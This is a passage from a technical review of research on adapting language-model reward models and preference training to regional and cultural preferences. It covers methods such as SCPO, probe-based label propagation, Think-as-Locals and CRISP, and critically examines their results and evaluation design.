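Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, built a much larger set for small models, covering 11 cultures, each represented by one language. It has 17,439 questions about particular cultures, 1,138 that apply to any culture and about 6,700 harmless ones. Most are hostile questions written by a language model. The team generated a separate set of test questions in a similar way, one of which asks how Arab xenophobia keeps Arabs from embracing new ideas. A good answer to such a question rejects the premise.

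The method the paper describes relies on models for the preference labels, although the abstract refers to feedback from diverse annotators. In one type of pair, a Llama model instructed to be safe wrote the preferred answer, and a Mistral model instructed to be harmful wrote the rejected one. In the other type, both answers were safe and GPT-4 chose between them. Seven students per culture checked the test questions, but they did not choose the preferred answers.

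Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on this set with DPO and with ORPO, which combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one. The percentages of harmful answers to single questions were:

| Model | Culture-specific questions (before / DPO / ORPO) | General questions (before / DPO / ORPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi (4B) | 35.6 / 56.4 / 2.4 | 9.3 / 32.6 / 3.1 |
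| Mistral (7B) | 72.0 / 38.7 / 2.4 | 17.7 / 14.7 / 3.1 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 35.0 / 14.1 / 2.2 | 36.1 / 11.6 / 1.2 |

Mistral's rate of harmful answers fell from 71.96% to 2.35% on culture-specific questions and from 17.69% to 3.07% on general ones. The paper's best-known figure, a fall from 71.96% to 3.07%, combines the starting rate of the first test with the final rate of the second. DPO made Phi considerably worse on both tests, while ORPO nearly eliminated harmful answers with the same data. The choice of training method can matter as much as the data, so a failed DPO run doesn't necessarily mean the preference pairs were bad.

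The trained models refused harmless questions about as often as before, so training had not simply made them refuse everything. But Llama-Guard-2, a safety filter, both checked the training answers and helped judge the results, which favours models that learned to give answers the filter accepts. The task also has little to do with regional preference, because a reply that rejects an insult to Arabs would probably be acceptable in both Cairo and Seoul, and no local people had to say what they preferred. AI labels may be good enough for protecting against stereotypes, but they can't replace local judgements about tone or values.

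### Spreading a few hundred labels

If local judgements are expensive, a developer could collect a few hundred and use them to label many more pairs automatically. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, do this with a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They run both answers from up to 500 labelled pairs through the model and record the activations $h$ at the last token, from layers just past the middle. They then fit a linear probe, a very small classifier, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones:

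$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

For each new pair, the probe labels the answer with the higher value of $f$ as "preferred". It can label 50,000 pairs this way, and DPO or a similar method then trains the language model on them. The probe is in effect a tiny scalar reward model on top of a frozen language model, although Galatolo and Beloucif don't present it as one. Training the probe takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. Labelling 50,000 pairs adds about 70% to the time for preference training, but sharing computations between the two steps would remove most of that extra time.

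The probe's labels are noisy. On HH-RLHF, a set of English pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, they match the human labels 58–62% of the time, so at best about 19,000 of 50,000 are wrong. However, human annotators agree with one another only slightly more often on this dataset, about 63% of the time.

With 500 human labels and DPO, using a probe to spread the labels to more pairs beat training on the 500 pairs alone for four of five models. For the largest, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the judge preferred the probe-trained version 47% of the time and the version trained on the 500 pairs 29%. For a Gemma model the difference was only 0.4 points. Galatolo and Beloucif report that training on human labels alone becomes better somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, although in their figures the probe-trained Gemma is already behind at 1,000. PRISM and CARE have around this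 many comparisons for some populations, so the method is most relevant to groups with less data.

The paper also reports that probe labels can rival 50,000 human labels when the training method is IPO, a variant of DPO designed to resist overfitting. This claim looks doubtful because IPO models with *random* labels beat those with probe labels in all ten comparisons on Nectar and UltraFeedback, two other general datasets. Something other than label quality is therefore determining the results. Four human annotators did favour probe labels for one Llama model trained with IPO, but the automatic judge's result for that model was the opposite.

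Only one training test concerns a particular population. Galatolo and Beloucif trained the probe on 500 pairs from PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa, then used it to relabel all of PRISM, about 27,000 pairs. They trained models on the relabeled data and, for comparison, others on only the group's own pairs. To avoid an AI judge biased toward other populations' preferences, they measured how closely each model's answers resembled ones from the group's data. The models trained on the probe's labels came closer in six of eight settings (seven according to the paper's text), by up to 29%. But they had also trained on far more PRISM answers, which could increase the resemblance whatever the labels were. The PRISM experiment doesn't include a run with random labels, which would have tested this.

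The same experiment treats young people across a continent as one group, and its 500 labels come from those who use Prolific and write English. Galatolo and Beloucif warn that an unrepresentative sample will pass its biases on to every pair the probe labels. Labelling more pairs also doesn't widen the range of answers available to the probe.

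## Experiments with culturally weighted training losses

A developer with only a few hundred local judgements can also try to get more out of each one. Many of a country's preference pairs record choices that people almost anywhere would make, such as preferring a clear answer to a garbled one, and a global reward model already ranks most of those correctly. Oh and colleagues designed Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) to concentrate training on the other pairs. They presented it in 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and an earlier draft is titled *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. SCPO seems to be the only reward-model loss from 2025 or 2026 that weights pairs to fit a country's preferences.

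### How SCPO selects and weights pairs

SCPO needs a global reward model and a set of preference pairs from one country. Write $y_+$ for the answer that the annotator preferred and $y_-$ for the other one. The global model's gap on the pair is

$$\Delta = r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_+) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_-)$$

which is positive when the global model agrees with the annotator and negative when it doesn't. The method then has four steps:

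1. Score both answers with the global model.
2. Drop the pair if $\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability that the global model gives to the annotator's choice, is at or above a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, only the disagreement set remains, meaning the pairs on which the annotator and the global model choose different answers.
3. Give each remaining pair the weight $W = \min\left(e^{\Delta/\beta},\,1\right)$.
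4. Train a copy of the global model on the weighted Bradley–Terry loss, $-W\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$.

If the global model scores the rejected answer 1 point above the preferred one, the pair's weight is 0.37 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.61 at $\beta = 2$. If the rejected answer is 3 points ahead, the weight at $\beta = 1$ is only 0.05, so 20 such pairs count as much as one pair whose two answers the global model scores equally.

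Filtering therefore removes the pairs that the global model already predicts, and weighting reduces the influence of those where it gives the annotator's choice the lowest probability. Oh and colleagues call this strong disagreement "divergence". They want the trained model to learn subtle local differences while keeping widely shared knowledge and values. Their verbal definition of divergence appears to be reversed, because it calls a pair divergent when the global model gives the annotator's choice a *high* probability. The weight formula treats a low probability as divergent, and their examples follow the formula.

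### What the weights favour

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets most wrong. If the model's current gap on a pair is $d$, the size of the push is $1 - \sigma(d)$. SCPO starts from the global model, so at the first step $d$ equals $\Delta$. The paper doesn't work out what follows, but it takes one line. With $\beta = 1$, the push on a pair in the disagreement set is

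$$e^{\Delta}\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{1+e^{\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

This is the probability that the global model gave to the annotator's choice.

| Global model's gap | Probability of the annotator's choice | First push, ordinary loss | First push, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
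| −3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With the weighted loss, the new model at first learns most from pairs of responses that the global model scored almost equally. A choice the global model gave a 5% chance changes the new model no more than one it gave a 95% chance.

The effect doesn't wear off with more training, because the weights stay fixed. Suppose many people in a region judge the same two answers and a share $p$ of them choose the first. Let $D$ be the global model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. Without the filter, the weighted loss is lowest at a gap of

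$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{D}{\beta}$$

The first term is the gap that ordinary training would learn from the region's judgements. The second adds the gap between the global model's scores. If 80% of the region prefers the first answer and the global model scores it 1 point lower than the second, the new gap at $\beta = 1$ is 1.39 − 1 = +0.39, and the first answer still ranks higher. If the global model scores it 2 points lower, the gap is −0.61, and the new reward model ranks the second answer higher despite the region's preference. Raising $\beta$ to 2 would put the first answer back on top. The weighting therefore lets the global model's scores influence every pair, not just a few with odd labels, and $\beta$ sets how strong that influence is.

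Filtering has the opposite bias. At $\tau = 0.5$ it deletes every judgement that matches the global model's. If only 20% of a region disagrees with the global model about two answers, the filter keeps that 20% and discards the rest, so the training data look unanimous. The two steps' biases partly cancel, to an extent that depends on $\tau$ and $\beta$.

### Results in seven countries

Oh and colleagues trained on PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they took to represent majority opinion, and countries with 20 or fewer respondents. They put 85% of each country's participants in the training set and 15% in the test set, so no one's judgements appeared in both. The global model was OpenAssistant's small scalar reward model, which was also the starting point for each regional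 model. Elle also tested the OpenAssistant model and dates it to 2023.

The main comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on all of a country's pairs with equal weights. *PAFO* (2026) uses a similar procedure for minority groups, training a reward model on everybody's pairs and then continuing on the minority's. Averaged over the seven countries, the accuracies were:

| Training | All test pairs | Disagreement set | Other pairs |
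|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
| Filtering alone | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 36% |
| Weighting alone | 61.1% | 18.2% | about 92% |
| SCPO, untuned ($\tau$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 1) | 62.7% | 40.6% | about 78% |
| SCPO, tuned ($\tau$ = 0.7, $\beta$ = 1.1) | 63.4% | 28.7% | about 88% |

The last column follows from the other two and isn't in the paper. By definition, the global model is wrong on all of the disagreement set and right on everything else, so the disagreement set must contain about 41% of the test pairs.

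Filtering alone did badly because every label in its training data contradicted the global model, so the model learned to reverse the global model's ranking without learning when to. The last two columns show this pattern. Its scores are almost exactly those of a model that reversed a random 63% of the global model's judgments, which would score 63% on the disagreement set and 37% on the other pairs. Oh and colleagues say that filtering "destabilizes training", but the model may simply have fit its training data.

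The other rows show the two biases. Weighting alone moved the model back towards the global view, and it scored lower on the disagreement set than ordinary fine-tuning did. Adding the filter moved it away from that view again. After tuning, SCPO scored within 1.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning in both of the paper's columns.

This is partly because tuned SCPO no longer trains only on disagreements. At $\tau = 0.7$, the filter also keeps pairs on which the global model mildly agrees with the annotator. These make up about 30% of the retained pairs and carry full weight.

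Which version is best depends on how much weight the disagreement set gets. Oh and colleagues don't aim for the highest score on it because they regard a model that does well there but badly overall as skewed towards extreme opinions. They tuned for accuracy on all pairs, most of which the global model already ranked correctly. If the two sets counted equally, the untuned version would come first at about 59%, followed by tuned SCPO at 58% and ordinary fine-tuning at 57%.

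### Where the seven points come from

Oh and colleagues claim in their abstract improvements of "up to 7 points over the baseline model". On PRISM, only the gain in Mexico comes close to that. Untuned SCPO scored 67.7% there, against 60.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Untuned SCPO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in four of the other six countries, and its average across all six was 0.4 points lower. Tuning cut the gain in Mexico to 2.5 points.

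Mexico also has the smallest test set. The published percentages for single training runs are all multiples of 1/122, so there were 122 Mexican test pairs. A gain of 6.7 points therefore means about eight more correct answers. The error bars that Oh and colleagues report, under 2 points for Mexico, come from shuffling the training data and don't cover the choice of test participants. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) extracted 57,750 pairs from 1,394 PRISM participants, or about 41 each. At that rate, the 122 Mexican pairs came from roughly three people, and the result depends on their preferences.

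The average gain from tuned SCPO depends less on any single country. Tuned SCPO beat ordinary fine-tuning in five of the seven countries, though in one of those, South Africa, it only returned accuracy to about the level of the untouched global model (64.2% against 64.1%), after ordinary fine-tuning had lowered it to 61.8%. Across all seven countries, tuned SCPO got about 23 more pairs right than ordinary fine-tuning, out of roughly 2,265.

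That is a small margin for a method with two adjustable settings. Oh and colleagues tried nine values of $\tau$ and eleven of $\beta$, and they appear to have scored them on the same test pairs that they used for the final comparison, which would inflate the best result. Only $\tau$ values of 0.6 and 0.7 beat ordinary fine-tuning. The run at 0.5 averaged 61.0%, but the main results give 62.7% for what seem to be the same settings. That 1.7-point gap is larger than tuned SCPO's lead over ordinary fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues call SCPO robust for $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.9, but average accuracy over that range varies from 45.6% to 63.7%.

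A comparison with random filtering provides better evidence for the method. Oh and colleagues kept 58% of the pairs, chosen either by the global model's scores or at random, and weighted both sets in the same way. Selection by score reached 63.7%, and random selection reached 60.3%. Using the global model to pick pairs seems to help once the weighting is in place, perhaps because it offsets the weighting's bias.

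They also describe SCPO as up to 280% more data-efficient than training on all the pairs, since the filter keeps between a third and about half of them. Filtering doesn't reduce the cost of collecting the data, because the filter needs the annotator's choice to decide whether to keep a pair, so people still have to judge every pair. It also isn't clear that filtering saves computing time, since the earlier draft gives the same maximum of 1,024 training steps for the full and the filtered data.

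### A stronger global model

OpenAssistant's reward model is old and weak, so it has a lot of room for improvement. Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter reward model from Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It scored 62.6% on the seven countries' pairs before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning brought it to 62.9%, weighting alone to 63.0%, untuned SCPO to 61.4% and tuned SCPO to 61.8%. Filtering alone scored 39.1%, close to the 37.5% that would result from reversing all of the global model's choices.

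The gains nearly vanish, and full SCPO does slightly worse than the unchanged global model. The earlier draft has almost the same figures and concludes that filtering is less useful for Tülu 3. The final paper adds the qualifier "when hyperparameters are not tuned", but its tuned version still scores a point below ordinary fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped either. OpenAssistant's older model reached 62.1% after training on a country's preference pairs, about where Tülu 3 was before it had seen any. Much of what the older model learned from Chilean or Canadian participants may therefore have been how to judge chatbot answers in general. Oh and colleagues didn't check this by, for example, training the model on Australian pairs and testing it on Mexican ones. If it improved as much as it did with Mexican training data, the gain would have little to do with Mexico.

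Another possible reason is that PRISM's pairs contain little national signal for any method to find, given how much people in the same country disagreed. Oh et al. also warn that the English-language data may not represent preferences in Spanish or Hebrew.

### Survey questions as a test of reward models

The second evaluation uses GlobalOpinionQA, an Anthropic dataset of survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each option. For example, 79% of respondents in Chile and 54% in Mexico approved of the United States restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba. The reward model scores every option, and Oh and colleagues compare the resulting distribution with the country's answers. They calculate similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so a perfect match scores 100%.

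| Model | Chile | Australia | Mexico | Canada | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 83.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 83.2% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.3% |
| SCPO | 92.6% | 81.8% | 92.5% | 91.9% | 89.7% |

These are much larger improvements than on PRISM, but the choice of countries favours SCPO. South Africa is missing because GlobalOpinionQA has no data for it. New Zealand and Israel are missing, according to the paper, because ordinary fine-tuning had beaten SCPO there on PRISM. Leaving out the countries where a method did poorly on one test inflates its average on another if the two tests' results are related. The reason given for Israel doesn't hold in the final version, where tuned SCPO scores 67.8% on Israeli pairs and ordinary fine-tuning 66.0%. The table of GlobalOpinionQA results is identical in the draft, so Oh and colleagues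 seem to have carried it over without reconsidering which countries to include.

The comparison also omits ordinary fine-tuning, so the gains of about 9 points in three countries might come from the cultural weighting or simply from training on PRISM.

A more basic problem is that the measure, like Elle's, depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. If a country's answers to a hypothetical question split 50%, 30% and 20%, a model that gives all three options the same score gets 84%, while one that ranks them correctly with scores of 5, 0 and −5 gets 46%. Training that only shrinks the differences between scores can therefore produce a large gain on questions where opinion is divided. The results for Chile, Mexico and Canada after SCPO are within a point of one another, which would be a coincidence if each model had separately learned its own country's opinions. A shared change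 in scale seems at least as likely. Reporting how often each model ranks a country's most popular option first would distinguish between these explanations, since that figure doesn't depend on scale.

Neither evaluation measures general competence. Oh and colleagues ran no mathematics, coding or factual benchmark, and no general reward-model benchmark such as RewardBench. They propose SCPO for training chatbots, but didn't train one with any of their reward models. Tuned SCPO kept the global model's ranking on about 88% of the pairs the global model got right, which suggests it preserved most widely shared preferences. But two-thirds of PRISM's conversations are, by design, about values or local controversies, so this result is weak evidence of whether the model can still recognise a correct proof.

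### Error or cultural difference

SCPO gives a low weight to annotations that strongly disagree with the global model. This is sensible if such disagreement is usually annotator error, but if it reflects real differences between countries, SCPO discounts the preferences it was designed to capture.

Some of the paper's examples support the first reading. One of the most divergent answers in PRISM tells a user how many slices a cheesecake makes and then breaks off into computer code. Another responds to a user who feels disconnected from Christmas with a rambling, foul-mouthed story about a mother who passes out over her wine. Few developers would want to train a reward model for any country to favour these answers.

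In a third example, a user asks the chatbot what it dislikes about the National party, apparently New Zealand's, and it answers that the party is for white middle-aged people. Oh and colleagues class this as an unwarranted opinion. It may be, but it also concerns local politics, where a global reward model has little basis for a confident score. In a milder case, a South African participant preferred a reply that called the influence of the rich on government "a complex topic" to one that said some wealthy people do have significant influence. SCPO gives that choice a quarter of the normal weight. Nothing in the pair shows whether the choice was a mistake, a personal preference or one that many South Africans would agree with.

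Sometimes the global model is wrong. A Canadian asked how to start learning Japanese and whether they were too old. One response answered the question, while the other continued in the user's voice, with "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language." The participant preferred the first, but OpenAssistant's model scored the second 6.25 points higher. At $\beta = 1$ the participant's choice gets a weight of 0.002, so a pair that could have corrected the global model's error for users everywhere has almost no effect on training.

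Oh and colleagues reply that they use the global model only as a reference and don't assume it is correct. They say their weights don't sort content into good and bad. They also argue on statistical grounds that if some labels reflect real cultural preferences and others are noise, a label is less likely to reflect a real preference as the disagreement grows. They regard damping extreme preferences as a safeguard against using cultural alignment to entrench harmful content.

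The statistical argument for giving a low weight to labels that contradict the global model assumes that the region's preferences resemble those of the rest of the world. Suppose annotators make mistakes on 10% of pairs and, among pairs where the global model strongly prefers one answer, the region truly prefers the other in 5% of cases. A label against the global model then reflects a real regional preference about 32% of the time, and a low weight makes sense. But if the pairs are about religion and the region truly prefers the other answer in 80% of cases, the label reflects a real preference 97% of the time. A developer can't tell which case applies from the size of the global model's gap between the two answers.

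*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) presents a version of DPO for image generators whose stated aim is to make "minority samples less important". In its experiments, these samples include labels that the researchers flipped on purpose. The method gives a label less weight when the label looks like a minority preference. SCPO does much the same, even though it is meant to learn minority preferences rather than suppress them.

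### The opposite weighting

Oh and colleagues also tested the reverse of their scheme, using a weight of $\max\left(e^{-\Delta},\,1\right)$, which gives pairs more weight the more strongly the global model disagrees with them. With OpenAssistant's model, average accuracy fell to 56.6%, below the unmodified global model, while accuracy on the disagreement set rose to 46.7%. Accuracy for Chile matched ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy for Mexico, New Zealand and Canada came within 3 points of it, but accuracy dropped by 12 points for Australia and 11 for South Africa. With Tülu 3, average accuracy was 61.8%, the same as with tuned SCPO.

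This is some evidence against trusting strong disagreements more than other labels, but little evidence for trusting them less, because the opposite weight has no upper limit. A gap of 3 points against the annotator gives a weight of 20, and the Canadian pair about Japanese would count as 518 ordinary pairs. If the paper's divergence figures are ratios of this kind, as they appear to be, the cheesecake answer with the stray code would count as 129. A few bad labels could ruin a model trained this way even if most strong disagreements were real. A fairer trial would cap the weight at 2 or 3. Equal weighting, the middle option, is ordinary fine-tuning, which did about as well as SCPO.

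Measuring how often the global model disagrees with American and British participants in PRISM would help more than another weighting formula. The model disagrees with about 41% of pairs from the seven countries. If the figure for Americans is similar, the disagreement set mostly reflects individual taste, annotator error and the global model's faults, and calling it country-specific is misleading. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the set for convenience and that it doesn't capture authentic cultural values, but they don't report this comparison.

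Researchers could use the shared prompts in Community Alignment, but not PRISM, to measure how often people from the same country agree with one another but disagree with the global model. If nine out of ten Brazilians prefer the answer that a global model scores 3 points lower, carelessness is a poor explanation for the disagreement, and the weight should depend on their agreement instead of the global model's confidence.

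### Weighting people instead of pairs

A developer can also set weights without using a global reward model. Sana and colleagues weighted each annotator so that the group as a whole resembled a target population. They borrowed a method that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to draw a panel by lottery while meeting quotas. Their target was the adult population of the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

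They tried two versions on PRISM, using DPO to train Llama models without a separate reward model. The first trained only on the preference pairs from one panel of 145 people. The second kept all 1,394 participants and weighted each one's average loss by the probability that the lottery would select that person. They evaluated the results using 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers.

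The weighted 8-billion-parameter model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons (confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The model trained on the panel alone beat the unweighted one in 61.8%.

Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels that the lottery could draw. Both versions therefore aim at the same population, so it is hard to credit the panel's large advantage to representativeness. The advantage could be luck, since they drew only one panel. The panel model also made about 20 passes through its 5,737 pairs, while the others made two passes through ten times as many. Shorter training for the panel model narrowed the gaps slightly but left the order unchanged. The 2-point gain from weighting could come from better representation, or from the fact that the weighted loss, unlike the unweighted one, gives talkative participants no more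 influence than quiet ones.

The quotas don't include country. Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States, and 27 from the United Kingdom. A married, churchgoing Briton can represent an American with the same characteristics, and the method ignores any other differences between their countries. It could include a quota for country, but PRISM would have too few people to fill it.

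A different idea is to let the local judgements choose the weights. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every training pair a weight and adjust the weights to minimise the trained reward model's loss on a small, trusted target set:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(w)\big)$$

Here $\theta(w)$ is the reward model that results from training with weights $w$. The method computes how a slight change in each pair's weight would alter the target loss after a long stretch of training, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. It was tested on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with a target set of science, mathematics and coding preferences. The learned weights cut the loss on unseen target pairs by 15% compared with equal weights.

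Driss and colleagues didn't test their method on regional preferences, but it suits the dispute over SCPO. With Mexican judgements as the target, a pair that the global model strongly rejects would gain weight if training on it helped to predict *other* Mexican judgements and lose weight if it didn't, so nobody would have to decide beforehand whether disagreement means error. The difficulty is again the amount of data. Their two target sets had 3,000 and 6,796 pairs, while the test-set sizes in Oh and colleagues' study imply that PRISM has between about 800 and 3,100 pairs per country, from a few dozen people each. With a target set that small, the weights would probably fit the quirks of those few people.

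*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) changes the goal instead, requiring a reward model to rank pairs correctly at the same rate for every demographic group. Applied to countries, this requirement would stop a global model from serving one country much worse than the others. But the best possible accuracy is lower in a country where people's preferences differ more, so a model can equalise accuracy only by doing worse than it could in countries where people agree more.

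All these losses train a single score for each answer, so their designers have to choose how much weight to give each group's judgements. *CuMA* (2026) avoids that choice by adding a demographic profile to the model's input in the DPO loss, much as Ramesh and colleagues added the group's name.

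## Experiments with reward models given local norms or a value profile

Most of the reward models described so far inferred a region's standards from people's choices. A developer can also write the standards down, as a list of local norms or a description of one user's values, and either train a reward model on them or show them to the model when it judges. This takes far fewer local judgements. But someone has to decide what the standards are, and in most of the experiments below a language model made many of those decisions.

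### Criteria before the verdict

Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed Think-as-Locals to fix the weaknesses that CARB had exposed in existing reward models. It trains a generative reward model to write out what a good answer would look like in the culture concerned, and then to judge by those criteria. The training has four steps:

1. The model reads a prompt and two answers, writes its criteria and names the better answer. It makes several attempts at each pair.
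2. An attempt earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.
3. The attempt earns a further reward, positive or negative, for its criteria.
4. Group relative policy optimization compares each attempt's total with the average for that pair and makes the better attempts more likely.

For the third step, the training program swaps the model's verdict for the correct one, $j$, and checks whether the written reasoning $z$ made that verdict more probable. With $|j|$ for the verdict's length in tokens, the reward is roughly

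$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{|j|}\Big[\log p(j \mid x,a,b,z) - \log p(j \mid x,a,b)\Big]$$

Suppose the verdict is a single token. If its probability is 60% without any reasoning and rises to 90% after the criteria, the reward for the criteria is 0.41. If the probability falls to 30% instead, the reward is -0.69.

Criteria therefore count as "sound" if they lead the model to the labelled answer. Nobody from the culture reads them, so a false claim about Chinese etiquette gets the same reward as a true one if it points to the right answer. But the criteria reward does encourage criteria that affect the verdict, and the reasons a chatbot gives for its answers don't always do that. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed one reward at a time, accuracy fell most without the correctness reward. Removing the criteria reward mainly made the length of the responses erratic.

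They trained on HelpSteer3, CARE and pairs of their own, and tested on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of the two benchmarks:

| Model | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after Think-as-Locals | 77.1% → 80.4% | 62.6% → 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before → after | 80.4% → 84.0% | 63.6% → 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before → after | 86.0% → 89.5% | 71.4% → 84.3% |
| RM-R1 (7B), original → retrained on the same data | 77.8% → 79.2% | 54.6% → 75.5% |

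Even the smallest of the three beat Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0% on these parts of CARB. Most of the improvement probably comes from the training data. RM-R1 (last row), another team's reward model that reasons before it judges, gained 21 points on CARB just from retraining on Zhang, Chen and colleagues' data, and Think-as-Locals was only 3.3 points better at the same size. If those training pairs closely resemble CARB's, the scores are weaker evidence of cultural judgement in general. The comparison also lacks a scalar model trained on the same pairs, which is needed to tell whether writing criteria helps at all.

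Zhang, Chen and colleagues then repeated their surface-cue tests, in which they reversed an answer's content or edited it superficially. After training, the model responded more to reversed content and less to superficial edits. When the model wrote its criteria first, the effect of superficial edits dropped sharply and the reversal became the main influence. This is the intended result, but the test still relies on answer probabilities instead of the model's verdicts.

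### From written norms to a scalar reward model

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the norms and produces ordinary preference pairs. The team collected 1,629 norms, such as a German one about opening a present as soon as you receive it, from three existing benchmarks. GPT-5.5 placed each norm in up to three social settings and wrote a scenario and a question that hint at the norm without stating it. Other copies of GPT-5.5 checked that a reader could infer the norm from the scenario, and revised or discarded scenarios that failed. This left 4,430 scenarios from 19 cultures.

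Ten language models answered the questions, and Yuan and colleagues generated extra answers to widen the range of quality. GPT-5.6 Sol was shown the norm and scored each answer from 1 (a clearly inappropriate action) to 5 (a fully appropriate one). These scores are ordinal, meaning they rank answers without measuring how much better one is than another, so the team used only their order. They paired answers to the same scenario, labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred and dropped ties. The reward models learned from at most eight pairs for each of 3,521 training scenarios, or no more than about 28,000 pairs in total.

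The team trained two scalar reward models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. When scoring an answer, each model receives the culture's name, the scenario and the answer, but not the norm. The same model can therefore score the same answer differently for different cultures.

For the best-of-N test, six small chatbots wrote 16 answers to each question. NormCompass is the team's own set of 222 test scenarios, whose norms did not appear in training, and it keeps the 1–5 scale. CultureForest is a separate benchmark with its own scoring. The average scores of the selected answers were:

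| Reward model choosing among 16 answers | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP, 0.6B | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, 4B | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2, 4B | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM, 27B | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 3.83 | 55.4 |

On NormCompass, both CRISP models beat a general reward model with 70 billion parameters. The lead is small, though, and for answers written by Gemma-2-9B the 70-billion-parameter model chose slightly better than the larger CRISP model. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored both the training and the test answers, so CRISP was tested by the same judge it had learned to imitate. Two human annotators, who could also see the norms, agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as much as with each other. This shows that the judge applies the written norms much as a person would, but not that the norms are right, since two people can't have been locals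 in all 19 cultures.

CultureForest is a better test because its own verifier checks each answer against three norms, though it isn't fully independent of CRISP, since Yangfan Ye and Xiaocheng Feng worked on both. The larger CRISP model beat random choice by 3.3 points on CultureForest. All seven general reward models in the full comparison did worse than random choice with 16 candidates, and worse than they did with eight. A model that even slightly favours answers that score well on CultureForest should do better with more candidates, so general preferences seem to run slightly counter to what the benchmark rewards.

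A test with matched answers suggests how. For each scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one answer that follows the local norm, one that is pleasant but vague, and one that is equally polite but goes against the norm. General reward models usually preferred the answer that follows the norm to the vague one, but were much less reliable at preferring it to the one that goes against the norm. In a scenario about a farewell gift at a German workplace, they favoured thanking everyone warmly and opening the present later in private, while CRISP favoured following the norm and opening it in front of the group. GPT-5.6 Sol also filtered these answers and had scored CRISP's training data, so this test isn't independent evidence either.

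Yuan and colleagues then trained three chatbots with the larger CRISP model as the reward. NormCompass scores rose by 0.24 to 0.73 points. On CultureForest, Qwen3-8B gained nothing and a distilled DeepSeek model gained 11.9 points. Part of the DeepSeek model's improvement came from better formatting. If only correctly formatted answers count, its gain falls from 0.73 to 0.42 points on NormCompass and from 11.9 to 9.2 points on CultureForest. Adding a classifier that sees the norm and rewards answers whose stated reasons rely on it raised NormCompass scores further for all three chatbots.

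Training Qwen3-4B with the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model lowered its CultureForest score from 56.2 to 24.0 but raised its NormCompass score from 3.27 to 3.52. Yuan and colleagues take the drop as a sign that CRISP gives a more dependable signal. That may be so, but two tests of culturally appropriate behaviour shouldn't give such different results for the same chatbot. One of them may be affected by something else about the answers, such as their length, which is worth checking before crediting CRISP with the whole difference.

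### Rewards that check answers against a list

A developer can also skip the preference pairs and have a chatbot compare each answer with the norms during training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for nine countries in *CultureRL*. They picked 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries' most common answers differ, sorted them into eight themes, and turned each country's most common answer to each question into a statement such as "family is very important in my life".

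During training, the program finds the theme closest to the user's question and passes the relevant country's statements to GPT-4o-mini, which judges the answer. An answer scores +1 if it supports at least one statement and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or unrelated. The method needs 500 questions per country and no model answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments by hand on 101 cases involving Chinese norms and found 81% correct. The published check doesn't cover the other eight countries.

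The resulting chatbots matched survey answers about 3 to 4 points more closely, on average, than chatbots fine-tuned on example answers. This was to be expected because the reward came from the same survey. For most countries, they also did better than the fine-tuned chatbots on a different questionnaire, based on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture.

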